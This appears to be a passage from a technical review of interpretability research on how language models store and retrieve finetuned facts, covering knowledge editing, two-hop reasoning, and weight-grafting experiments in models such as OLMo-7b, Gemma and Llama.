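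Which weight changes carried the fact also depended on the training text. Zhang, Li and Wu wrote a second set of texts that conveyed each fact indirectly, for example by giving several cities a colour and then stating the colour of Andoria's capital. After training on these texts, simple recall depended on the lowest third of the layers too, and LLaMA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 98.8% instead of 58.2%. Feng and colleagues used one plain sentence pattern per relation, so their results might differ with other texts. But Zhang, Li and Wu's conclusion that usable facts are only in the lower layers doesn't fit the second-hop results in OLMo-7b, where changes in the late layers carried the implication.

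### Should a fact be edited at every depth?

Based on the freezing experiment, Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts at every point in the model, because someone who edits a fact usually can't know whether later questions will use it as a first or a second hop. Hase and colleagues had found that edits succeed at many layers regardless of what causal tracing suggests, but edits that succeed on the fact itself can still differ in what the model is able to infer from it.

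Their table only partly supports this. Neither group of layers alone was enough for both kinds of implication, so a general-purpose edit does need early and late changes. But for second-hop facts, training only the last 8 layers worked better than training every layer, with a mean rank of 0.50 compared with 1.80. Removing the early changes after training every layer left the rank at 1.85, so they don't seem to have interfered at test time. If the difference is real, it is more likely that the early changes reduced the training error early in training, leaving the late layers less to learn. Training all the layers doesn't guarantee a full copy of the fact at each depth.

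Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested deliberate edits at two depths in GPT-J. After ordinary edits to shallow MLPs, the model answered 64.29% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.93% when it was the second. They then added an edit in deeper MLPs, using a prompt that refers to the subject indirectly. To change the capital of Spain, for instance, they used "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The table shows how much each part of the method contributed on a set of multi-hop questions.

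| Edit | Accuracy on multi-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Shallow MLPs, direct prompt | 15.94% |
| Shallow MLPs, then deeper MLPs with the direct prompt | 17.69% |
| Shallow MLPs, then shallow MLPs again with the indirect prompt | 15.07% |
| Shallow MLPs, then deeper MLPs with the indirect prompt | 28.38% |

Adding depth alone helped very little, and so did the indirect prompt alone. This may be because a deep MLP receives quite different activations when the prompt names Spain than when the model has just inferred Spain from Barcelona, so a key recorded from the first case may not match the second. Combining the two may also have helped simply because the researchers built the indirect prompts from the same collection of facts as the test questions, so the edit may have given the model some practice on questions of that type.

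Finetuning at all depths can fail on multi-hop questions even when the new fact is the first hop. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used LoRA to change facts in three models of seven to eight billion weights. LoRA adds small low-rank changes to weight matrices, in this case the attention and MLP matrices of every layer. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts. But a model that had learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan often couldn't name the head of state of that person's country. All three models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with their original facts.

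Shi traced the problem to the activation at the phrase that describes the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers up to the 24th of 28 still use this activation for the second hop. At the 24th layer, it was closer to the new country's activation than to the old country's in just 38% of cases. Replacing it with the unedited model's activation for the new country roughly doubled accuracy. So the second hop still worked, but changing weights in every layer had not given it the right input. Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the activation at one layer towards the one for the new country, which raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

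*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the information is present but in the wrong layers. After finetuning on new biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them but answered only 12.4% of the questions that required chaining two facts. Copying the activation at the entity named in the question from one layer to another within the same model raised accuracy to 50.4% with the most effective choice of layers. This is an upper limit on what moving the information could achieve, because the researchers chose the layers by whether they led to correct answers, but it shows that many failures were not due to missing knowledge.

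Storing each fact at a suitable depth doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught Llama 3 8B invented marriages by training only layers 0 to 12, and the spouses' invented birthplaces by training only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions about other couples. When asked directly for the birthplace of someone's spouse, the model still scored at about chance. If the order of storage had been the only obstacle, it should have done much better.

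Balesni and colleagues may not have chosen the right layers, however. In OLMo-7b, second-hop facts supported implications only when the last 8 of its 32 layers could learn them. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, Balesni and colleagues placed second-hop facts just before the last 8. Their task was also harder, because both facts were new, whereas Feng and colleagues always paired a new fact with one from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn against reading too much into a study that links only people and cities.

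Editing at many depths also causes damage, as He and colleagues' six-layer edits showed. In Shi's experiments, finetuning all layers on one changed fact preserved only 26% to 42% of what the models had known about other subjects of the same relation. AlphaEdit, which changes only early MLPs, preserved at least 93%. But AlphaEdit's accuracy was only 2% to 12% on questions that referred to the subject of the edited fact indirectly, as the landmark questions do.

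## At which words and in which components is a finetuned fact retrieved?

Freezing or resetting a layer affects every token in the prompt. Feng and colleagues used this method to show that the last 8 layers of OLMo-7b matter for some implications, but they could not tell whether the model uses those layers' new weights at a person's name, at the last token or somewhere in between. A graft can be much more selective. In the earliest grafts of this kind, researchers chose individual weights to move, and in later ones they also chose the tokens at which the new weights apply.

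### Grafting with a learned mask

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that would carry a finetuned skill over to the old model. They worked mainly with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks like BERT, and finetuned it on 13 tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. If $W$ stands for the old weights, $W'$ for the finetuned ones and $L$ for the error on the task, the problem is to find the mask $\gamma$ that solves

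$$\min_{\gamma \in \{0,1\}^d,\ \|\gamma\|_0 \le s} L\big(\gamma \circ W' + (1-\gamma)\circ W\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\|\gamma\|_0$ the number of ones in the mask. The expression in brackets is the same graft as $W + \gamma \circ (W' - W)$.

Nobody can try out all possible masks, and gradient descent can't adjust an entry that jumps between 0 and 1. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore replaced the mask with a smooth version,

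$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \circ (1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\circ \sigma(S).$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ selects the few weights that finetuning moved furthest. $S$ contains one adjustable number per weight, and $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1. All the values $\sigma(S)$ start close to 0, so the mask starts as $\gamma_{\text{base}}$. Raising an entry of $S$ removes a weight that was in the mask or adds one that was not. The search took only 100 gradient steps, which kept the mask close to its starting point.

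Masks with at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) retained at least 95% of the finetuned model's accuracy on every task in the larger of two training settings. With less training data, a few tasks fell slightly below 95%. For GPT-2, 0.05% of the weights were enough. Masks of the same size made up of the weights that had changed most did much worse, so how much a weight changes is a poor guide to how useful it is.

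Dividing the graft's accuracy by the finetuned model's slightly overstates how well the graft works, because guessing alone would get some answers right. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the finetuned model 88.0%. The graft therefore reached 96% of the finetuned model's accuracy but only 91% of its gain over the 50% expected from guessing.

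A more serious caveat is that the result depends on the optimiser. The small masks came from models finetuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues finetuned on a single task with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, they found no small mask that worked well. They found working small masks again when they penalised the total movement of the weights during finetuning, or when they trained on eight tasks together. How compactly the weights store a skill therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

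The search may also do some of the learning, since it uses examples of the task. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to choose takes about 125,000 bits, over ten times the 10,000 bits needed for the 1,000 facts in the earlier estimate. The search can't use much of this capacity in 100 steps, but a successful mask still shows only that one small set of weights is sufficient, and other sets might be too.

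*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) penalised the size of the mask directly and recovered 99% of finetuned performance with 1% of the weights. The masks drew especially heavily on LayerNorm, the steps that rescale vectors between components. LayerNorm has one scale and one offset for each dimension of the residual stream, so it can adapt a model to an unfamiliar kind of text but can hardly link one name to one city. Results for skills such as classifying reviews may therefore not apply to facts.

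In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues later extended learned masks to edited facts, training a single mask over weights that ROME and MEMIT had edited. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of edits it had not been trained on. Because it works on edits outside its training set, the mask must be picking up something the edits have in common, not the location of any particular fact.

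### Changing the weights from token to token

All of these masks apply at every token of the prompt. Nief and colleagues let the mask differ between token positions $t$, which they call dynamic weight grafting:

$$\tilde W_t = W + \gamma_t \circ (W' - W).$$

Take the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" and suppose that the new weights should apply only at the actor's name. The procedure is then:

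1. The model processes the tokens of "Keanu Reeves" with the finetuned weights and stores the attention keys and values from every layer.
2. It processes "starred in a movie with" using the old weights. Attention at these tokens can look back at the stored keys and values.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities of the next token at "with".

In this example, anything the model learned in finetuning can affect the answer only through the name. An ordinary model never works like this, so the method shows at which words using the new weights makes a difference. Grafting all the weights at one token doesn't show which layers made the difference there.

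Activation patching overwrites the residual stream, which a graft does not do. At the last token, for example, patching an early layer may disrupt which information attention retrieves from the rest of the prompt, and patching a late layer may delete what attention has just retrieved.

Mixing finetuned and original weights could have failed because finetuning changed the activations too much for the original weights to use them. The mixtures that worked suggest that the activations remained compatible. A failed graft is harder to interpret, since the fact may be missing or the two sets of weights may be mismatched.

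### Enrichment at the name and recall at the end

Nief and colleagues built three datasets, each with 1,000 film relations and about 10,000 training examples. One combines invented films with real actors, another uses invented films and actors, and the third shuffles the casts of real films. Some training texts resemble short encyclopedia articles that name two actors and give details such as the film's genre, setting and box-office earnings. Others are single sentences or questions with answers. Each test prompt contains one actor's name, and the model has to supply the co-star's, either in a headline like the one above or in answer to a question, after the words "An actor named".

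They finetuned four fairly small models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers), Pythia (2.8 billion, 32 layers), Gemma (2.2 billion, 18 layers) and Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion, 16 layers). They measured success mainly by top-five accuracy. The table summarises the results of grafting all the weights at some tokens and none at the others.

| Tokens with finetuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as good as the fully finetuned model |
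| First actor's name only | Good in some cases, with GPT-2 XL apparently the strongest |
| Last token only | Much better in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| All tokens except these two places | Close to zero |

The models can therefore retrieve a finetuned fact in two ways. In "enrichment", the new weights add information about the co-star to the stream at the actor's name, and the old weights at the last token can extract it. This resembles the first step in Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall facts. In "recall", the model processes the name with its old weights, so the stream there contains nothing about the new film. The new weights at the last token then supply the co-star just before the model answers.

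The bottom row of the table tests whether the new weights are necessary in these two places. It removes them from both at once, because a model with two routes may still answer correctly after losing one. The words in between, such as "starred in a movie", contributed almost nothing on their own, even though the model processed them with fully finetuned weights.

Feng and colleagues found high informative scores at the same two positions, the name and the last token, using a different method, a larger model (OLMo-7b) and facts about cities.

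### Differences between the models

The weak recall route in GPT-2 XL and Pythia is difficult to explain with only four models. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which can extract a relation from a name that has not been enriched. But the models also differ in their training data, how they represent token order, their activation functions and their depth. The two with weak recall have 48 and 32 layers, while the two with strong recall have 18 and 16. Nief and colleagues mention depth as a possible reason for the strong enrichment in GPT-2 XL. They also found signs of another route in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, in which tokens between the name and the end may extract the information and pass it on, but they did not investigate it further.

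The published sample outputs suggest some caution about the strong recall in the newer models too. For Gemma with new weights only at the last token, the right name was among the top five predictions in four of five samples but came first in only one. In four Llama samples, the new weights were used everywhere except at the first actor's name, which should leave the recall route intact, yet the right name never ranked higher than sixth. The leading predictions were mostly first names or pieces of names, none with a probability above 12%. In these samples, Llama seems to have retrieved the type of answer needed, a name, but not the right one. These few samples can't establish how reliable the route is, but they show how much its success can vary between prompts.

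The measure may favour recall over enrichment. A model with new weights at the last token has learned to put an actor's name after "starred in a movie with". With old weights there, it may give other continuations a higher probability. In each of five samples from GPT-2 XL with old weights at both the name and the last token, the most probable next token was "her" or "his", with a probability of about 4% to 6%. Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing weights makes predictions less certain, so that common words become the most probable. A simpler possible explanation here is that the old model would also have predicted "her" or "his".

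An enriched name could therefore raise the right co-star above all other actors but still leave it outside the top five, behind pronouns and articles. Ranking only the actors on a closed list would separate picking the right actor from predicting a name at all. The question format also helps, because a name should follow "An actor named" whichever weights the model uses at the end.

### Attention output and late MLPs

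To find out which components retrieve the fact at the last token, Nief and colleagues needed a recipient model that could already complete such sentences, but not with the right answer. In one experiment, they used a recipient trained on each pair of actors in only one order, for instance with Werner Herzog always before Nicolas Cage. Models trained this way usually fail when prompted in the opposite order. The donor had been trained on both orders, and they grafted some of its components into the recipient at the last token.

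Attention has query, key and value matrices, and also an output matrix, usually called O, which converts what the heads have picked up into the vector they add to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, grafting O and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the MLPs. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers, about four in each model. Leaving out O and grafting the MLPs alone reduced top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

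Nief and colleagues interpret this to mean that O triggers the right lookup and the late MLPs carry it out. In key-value memory terms, O would supply an activation that matches the right keys. The results are also compatible with O storing part of the fact itself, because the graft would need both parts under either explanation. Geva and colleagues had found attention heads in GPT-2 whose matrices mapped subjects to their attributes.

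Within the MLPs, the fact was also spread across both matrices. Grafting O with either the first matrix, which contains the keys, or the second, which contains the values, recovered some of the performance, but good performance required both MLP matrices. ROME rewrites only the second matrix, so its edits can produce the right answer without resembling the changes that ordinary finetuning makes.

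These experiments leave open whether the recipient already had some useful trace of the pair, since it had read both names together in one order. A second design avoids this by combining three models:

- the pretrained model, which knows none of the film relations;
- a task model, finetuned on similar sentences about other actors and other films;
- a relation model, finetuned on the relations that the test asks about.

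Nief and colleagues built a hybrid from the weights of three models. At the last token, the upper half of the layers used the query, key and value matrices from the task model and the output matrix and MLPs from the relation model. At the first actor's name, they tried different components from the task model in all layers. The remaining weights came from the pretrained model.

Grafting the task model's query, key and value matrices at the name brought top-five accuracy to 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Adding its O matrix there improved the results further, but adding its MLPs there instead made little difference compared with grafting only at the last token.

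In this hybrid, only O and the MLPs in the upper layers had been trained on the tested pairs, and they acted only at the last token. In Gemma at least, these weights can hold much of what links an actor to a co-star. Earlier processing of the name seems to be necessary, but only in a way that helps with the task in general, perhaps by making the name easier for attention at the last token to pick up. It doesn't seem to have to add information about the particular co-star. The evidence for Llama is much weaker, since about two-thirds of the answers were outside the top five. The right baseline for both figures is a hybrid with task weights in place of the relation weights. That hybrid would also favour first names, so it would sometimes be right by chance when the co-star has a common one like Michael or John.

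The hybrid's result is compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that disabling attention harmed the extraction of facts more than disabling MLPs. Disabling a component tests whether the model needs it at all, while a graft tests whether the model needs the changes that training made to it. Attention at the last token must still fetch the name, but it can do so with weights that were never trained on this actor's new film, because fetching a name works the same way for every actor.

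### Shuffled casts, gentler training and real articles

Nief and colleagues used a dataset of real films with shuffled casts, which puts Keanu Reeves in *The Departed*, to test whether the routes change when new information conflicts with old. To their surprise, the position grafts showed much the same pattern as with invented films, for both invented and real actors. They conclude that models can freely manipulate such relations even when doing so overwrites existing knowledge.

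"Overwrite" may be too strong for what this test shows. A prompt such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" doesn't name a film, and a real actor has many co-stars, so the model can give the new name without contradicting what it learned about the cast of *The Departed*. A better test would name the film, then check whether the old or the new cast member ranks higher and whether the true cast returns when the new weights are missing at one of the two places. The shuffled data do show that a model can retrieve a new relation between familiar names at the same two places where it retrieves one between names it has never seen.

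How well a single route works also depends on the training. The main runs lasted ten epochs and used roughly ten texts per relation, with a fifth held out for validation, so a model could see the same pair of actors about 80 times. Feng and colleagues had shown each of their sentences only 8 times. Such intensive training made the models forget other things, so Nief and colleagues repeated it with a learning rate ten times lower and 10,000 additional examples of web text and film reviews. The overall pattern remained, but enrichment and recall each became weaker on their own. Heavy repetition may therefore be part of the reason that either route can suffice alone. With gentler training, the model may store an incomplete version of the fact in each place and need both to give the right answer.

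An experiment with less artificial text gave similar results. Nief and colleagues finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five machine-written rephrasings of each article. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token again came close to the fully finetuned model, while using them everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Each route alone recovered only part of the performance, and less than with the invented data. The researchers also counted answers in the top 50 to make the effects easier to see. Twenty films are a small sample, and some of the answers could have been in Gemma's pretraining data, since a film's cast may have been public before its release. Natural articles also mention actors in varying orders, which makes it harder to say exactly what the model had to learn.

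Nief and colleagues acknowledge that their component results cover only a small fraction of the possible grafts. Llama has 16 layers, and each has three parts that can be grafted or left alone: the query, key and value matrices together, the O matrix, and the MLP. That allows $2^{48}$ combinations, or about 280 trillion, at a single token. An untested combination might reveal another route or show that a smaller set of weights is enough. Nief and colleagues also report no error bars, so small differences between grafts are weak evidence. In Gemma, for example, grafting O and the MLPs did better than grafting the complete layer, which they attribute to shifts in the model's uncertainty rather than harm from the other attention weights.

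All the questions tested need only one hop, from an actor to a co-star, and both routes lead to the same answer. The routes would probably not be equally useful for a question about the co-star's native language, which needs a second hop. When the model recalls the co-star in the last quarter of its layers, very few layers remain to look up the language. This is probably also why OLMo-7b did badly on languages when only its last 8 layers had learned where people live.

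## Can the ability to draw an implication be moved to a model that learned different facts?

When finetuning teaches OLMo-7b that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the layers that map "Tokyo" to "Japanese" can use the new fact immediately, even though they learned that mapping before finetuning. To explain how these layers come to work with new facts, Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns to extract implications when it is trained on the implication of a fact it has already learned.

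Suppose a model learns from one page that a novelist lives in Rome, and later trains on a page that mentions she speaks Italian. The model can lower its error on the later page by memorising her language as a separate fact. It can also learn to retrieve the stored city and convert it into a language, which helps with everyone else whose city it knows. On this view, training can store facts in almost any form, because the parts of the model that read them develop afterwards and adapt to that form.

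If this is right, a model that is trained on all the implications before the facts shouldn't learn to extract facts, because it has none to extract yet. The weight change from training on implications should also contain the mechanism that extracts facts, so it should work in a model that has learned different facts.

### Implications before facts, or after them

To make the test fair, Feng and colleagues used implications that pretraining can't have prepared the model for. They paired their 20 cities with 20 animals at random, for example Tokyo with the tiger, and invented two verbs. "John Doe dax Tokyo" is a fact, and "John Doe wug the tiger" is its implication. No training sentence links Tokyo to the tiger directly, so the model can learn the link only from people who appear in both kinds of sentence.

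They used 80 names for training, about four per city, and kept another 20 for the test. Each training sentence appeared eight times, in one of three orders:

- all the facts, then all the implications;
- all the implications, then all the facts;
- facts and implications shuffled together.

In the first two orders, they reset the optimiser halfway. They then finetuned each model on dax sentences about the 20 new names and measured how high it ranked the right animals, which it had never seen paired with those names.

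All three OLMo models learned the facts and implications they were trained on. On the new names, the models trained with facts first or with everything shuffled did much better than the one trained with implications first. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the implications-first model still got its training implications right. It had apparently learned them in a form that did not carry over to new names. Feng and colleagues conclude that what a model learns from a sentence depends on what it has already learned, so two models can do equally well on the same training data and still differ in what they can infer later.

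The implications-first model's mean rank on the new implications also fell a little during the final finetuning, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. In Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, training on facts first was sometimes better than training on implications first and sometimes only about as good, and in some settings both orders led to a fair amount of generalisation. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a further mechanism they have not identified.

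Overlap between names might explain why some generalisation survives in the wrong order, though this is only a guess. After training on implications alone, the four or so people who share the tiger may have similar activations in the upper layers. When the model then learns that all four go with Tokyo, it could build a link from the tiger to Tokyo. Finetuning on a new resident of Tokyo might partly work through that link, raising "tiger" as a way of raising "Tokyo".

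### The graft in five steps

The second prediction needs a copy of the model that has learned different facts. Feng and colleagues kept the link between cities and animals but randomly reassigned the 80 names, so that John Doe might now go with Paris. Call the original facts $F$ and the counterfactual facts $F'$. The procedure is then:

1. Train the model on the facts $F$, which gives the weights $W_F$.
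2. Continue training on the implications of $F$, which gives $W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}}$.
3. Subtract, to get the weight change $W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}} - W_F$.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the counterfactual facts, which gives $W_{F'}$.
5. Add the weight change from step 3 to this copy:

$$W_{\mathrm{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}} - W_F).$$

The grafted model has never trained on a counterfactual implication. If the weight change contains only memorised answers, the model should name the tiger, John Doe's old animal. If the weight change lets the model work out the animal from the city, it should name the animal associated with Paris.

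For a control, they trained the original model, with weights $W$, directly on the implications without teaching it any facts first. They then grafted that weight change:

$$W_{\mathrm{control}} = W_{F'} + (W_{\mathrm{Impl}} - W).$$

The terms of the main formula can also stand in a different order:

$$W_{\mathrm{graft}} = W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}} + (W_{F'} - W_F).$$

In this form, the researchers start from a model that knows the original facts and their implications, and replace its facts with different ones. The resulting weights are identical, so the experiment tests whether one can replace a model's facts by subtraction and addition as much as it tests whether one can move an ability.

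### A toy model with two matrices

A very small network makes it clear why the two kinds of learning lead to different answers after the graft. Give every name, city and animal its own vector, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. A lower matrix $A$ turns names into cities and adds the result to the stream. A higher matrix $B$ reads the stream and produces the animal. For a name $n$, the network computes

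$$h = n + An, \qquad \text{output} = Bh.$$

Note that $B$ receives both the name and the city, because the stream still contains the name.

Suppose John goes with Tokyo and Jane with Paris, and the animals of these cities are the tiger and the lion. Training on the facts gives

$$A_F = c_{\mathrm{Tokyo}}\, n_{\mathrm{John}}^\top + c_{\mathrm{Paris}}\, n_{\mathrm{Jane}}^\top ,$$

so the stream for John becomes $n_{\mathrm{John}} + c_{\mathrm{Tokyo}}$. To learn the implications, $B$ can link cities to animals or names to animals:

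$$B_{\mathrm{city}} = a_{\mathrm{tiger}}\, c_{\mathrm{Tokyo}}^\top + a_{\mathrm{lion}}\, c_{\mathrm{Paris}}^\top, \qquad
B_{\mathrm{name}} = a_{\mathrm{tiger}}\, n_{\mathrm{John}}^\top + a_{\mathrm{lion}}\, n_{\mathrm{Jane}}^\top .$$

Both matrices give the tiger for John and the lion for Jane, so no test on the training names can tell them apart.

In the counterfactual copy, John goes with Paris and his stream is $n_{\mathrm{John}} + c_{\mathrm{Paris}}$. If the change to $A$ stopped when the implications began, the graft adds only $B$, and the results are

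$$B_{\mathrm{city}}\,(n_{\mathrm{John}} + c_{\mathrm{Paris}}) = a_{\mathrm{lion}}, \qquad
B_{\mathrm{name}}\,(n_{\mathrm{John}} + c_{\mathrm{Paris}}) = a_{\mathrm{tiger}} .$$

The link from cities to animals yields the counterfactual implication, and the memorised link from names to animals yields the original one.

Gradient descent would produce some of each. If $B$ starts at zero, one step on John's implication adds a multiple of $a_{\mathrm{tiger}}\,(n_{\mathrm{John}} + c_{\mathrm{Tokyo}})^\top$, leaving aside the part that lowers the other animals. This strengthens the tiger's links from John and from Tokyo equally. But with four people per city, four sentences strengthen the link from Tokyo and only one strengthens the link from John. After one small step on each sentence, $B$ is proportional to $4B_{\mathrm{city}} + B_{\mathrm{name}}$, and the grafted network's output for John is four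 parts lion and one part tiger. So a graft should carry over some memorised answers even when the model has mostly learned the link from cities. With more people per city, the memorised share should be smaller.

The control differs because it learns the implications before any facts. At that point $A$ is still zero, so the stream contains only the name and $B$ can learn only $B_{\mathrm{name}}$. This also explains why data order matters. A network that learns the implications first has no link from Tokyo to anything, so learning that a new person goes with Tokyo does not let it infer the tiger.

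### The result in OLMo-7b

Feng and colleagues measured the mean rank of the right answer among 20 options, where chance is 9.5.

| Model | Counterfactual implications | Original implications | Counterfactual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on counterfactual facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The graft improved the mean rank of the counterfactual implications from about chance to 1.13, while the control left it at 8.38. The control model instead ranked the original animals almost perfectly. Both grafts did little harm to the counterfactual facts. This result is close to what the toy network predicts and is good evidence that OLMo-7b had learned something about the cities that it could apply to new pairings. But the mean rank doesn't show how often the model would put the new animal first.

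The original implications also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, rather than staying near chance. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model partly memorised the implications as well as learning how to extract them. An earlier draft of the same work, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts* by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, made the stronger claim that weight arithmetic can transfer the extraction mechanism without the implications themselves. The numbers are the same in both versions, and the later wording fits them better.

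Memorisation may not explain all of this improvement. Training on "John Doe wug the tiger" could also strengthen the stored link from John to Tokyo, since a stronger link makes the right animal more probable. The graft would then carry some of the original facts, and John's old animal could come back through his old city. Averages over five random seeds are weak evidence of this. With the main experiment's training settings, the graft improved results on the original facts only from 9.1 to 8.4, but with a higher learning rate and 16 epochs it improved them from 8.4 to 6.5.

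### Learning rates, epochs and other models

The appendix to the published version reports the same experiment with four learning rates and four numbers of epochs, and gives mean ranks averaged over the five seeds. This table shows the OLMo results for eight epochs.

| Learning rate | Graft: counterfactual implications | Graft: original implications | Control: counterfactual implications |
|---|---|---|---|
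| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.6 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The main experiment used $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the only learning rate in this table at which the counterfactual answers did better than the original ones. The 1.13 at that rate is also somewhat better than the five-seed average of 1.7. In 11 of the 16 combinations of learning rate and epochs, the graft carried the original implications better than the counterfactual ones. The five exceptions were the four runs at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and one run at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, in which the two results were close, at 4.4 and 4.7.

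The number of epochs mattered most at the highest learning rate, where going from 4 to 16 epochs improved the counterfactual implications from 8.5 to 4.4. At $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the same increase improved them only from 2.4 to 1.5.

In all 16 combinations, the graft did better than the control on counterfactual implications, often by a wide margin, so the finding that the weight change contains some link from cities to animals looks solid for OLMo-7b. The stronger finding, that it contains mainly this link and only secondarily the memorised answers, holds for a narrow range of settings.

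The other three models favour the memorised answers more strongly. The next table shows each model at the setting that gave its best result on counterfactual implications. This slightly overstates how well the method works, because the settings were chosen using the same results that the table reports.

| Model | Rate and epochs | Counterfactual facts only | Graft | Control | Original implications after graft |
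|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, 16 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3-8b | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 8 | 10 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2-7b | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 8 | 11 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2-9b | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The first three columns of ranks are for counterfactual implications. The graft clearly helped in every model, but in all 48 settings tested for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it worked better for the original implications than for the counterfactual ones. In a few settings for Gemma and Qwen, it did no better than the control on counterfactual implications.

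Feng and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at out-of-context reasoning and memorise more instead, but they don't know why. The stage of pretraining may matter as well as the type of model, because their OLMo checkpoint comes from before annealing, while the other models appear from their names to be finished releases.

### Does the graft change the components that use new facts?

If the graft works by adding a link from cities to animals, the components it changes should be the downstream ones, which turn a retrieved city into an answer. Feng and colleagues checked this in OLMo-7b with two of their scores. They first treated the graft as a stretch of training and computed informative scores for the counterfactual implications, to find the components whose new weights helped. They then finetuned the grafted model on the dax facts of the 20 test names and computed downstream scores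 for the matching implications.

The two sets of scores had a statistically significant positive correlation, but a weak one. A component's score on one measure accounts for 10% of the variation in its score on the other for MLPs ($r^2 = 0.10$) and 7% for attention heads ($r^2 = 0.07$). Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures don't align perfectly, but still take the result to support the view that the weight change carries the downstream components.

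The match could be poor even if this view is right. The linear approximations have some error, and the graft also has to make the model predict some animal after "wug". A component that does only this would get a high informative score but not necessarily a high downstream score, because the grafted model already predicts an animal before it learns about the new names. Still, a correlation this weak can't show where the link from cities to animals is. The graft can't show this either, because it changes every layer.

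### What the control rules out

The control model learned the same implications as the model that supplied the main graft, and learned them well, but its weight change hardly helped with the counterfactual implications. So familiarity with the verb "wug", the list of 20 animals or the wording of the prompt can't explain the main result.

A general shift in the model's behaviour also does not easily explain the result. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that many published cases of out-of-context reasoning arise because LoRA finetuning in effect adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt, steering the model towards one concept. Such a vector could make animals in general more probable. But the 80 prompts differ only in the name, and the right answers are spread over 20 animals, so favouring the same animals on every prompt would leave the mean rank close to chance.

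However, the control differs from the main graft in two ways. Its source model didn't know which city went with which name, and it had never trained on any dax sentences. A weight change might fit better into a model trained on dax sentences if its source model had also trained on them, whatever they said. To separate these two differences, one could first teach a model the facts $F$ and then train it on implications that ignore the cities, so that two people from Tokyo have unrelated animals. This source model would have the same training history as the one in the main graft, but no consistent link to learn. If its weight change also failed on the counterfactual implications, the only remaining difference from the main graft would be the link from cities to animals.

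It is also unclear what the link attaches to. In the toy network it attaches to a vector for Tokyo, but a real model could attach the tiger to some trace that dax sentences about Tokyo leave behind. Both copies started from the same weights and trained on the same 80 names and 20 cities, so these traces may be alike in both. One test would be to ask the grafted model for the animal of someone it already associated with Tokyo from pretraining. If it output "tiger", the link would have to involve the model's ordinary knowledge of Tokyo.

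### A table of cities or a general ability

The experiment moves something narrower than a general ability to draw implications. Because cities and animals are paired arbitrarily, the weight change has to contain 20 separate links, such as Tokyo to the tiger. These links are themselves pieces of knowledge stored in weights. They count as part of the extracting machinery only because this test uses them as the second hop, whereas if the question were which animal is paired with Tokyo, the link to the tiger would be the fact being retrieved.

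No graft could supply the right animal for a new city such as Oslo, because the training data doesn't pair Oslo with an animal. Testing new cities would be informative if the implication followed a rule, for instance if each person's animal had the same first letter as their city. A weight change learned from Tokyo and Paris might then also work for a counterfactual resident of Oslo. If it did, the graft would have moved something more general than a list of city-animal pairs.

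The other obvious control to add is grafting only some of the layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses this design for a different purpose. It describes copying all the weights in a block of neighbouring layers from a reasoning-trained model into a matching instruction-tuned one, then moving the starting point two layers at a time to see how the effect changes. A similar sweep in the dax experiment could show whether grafting the last 8 layers is enough, as the freezing experiments suggest. If the memorised animals are in other layers, a partial graft might also transfer the counterfactual implications with fewer of the old answers.

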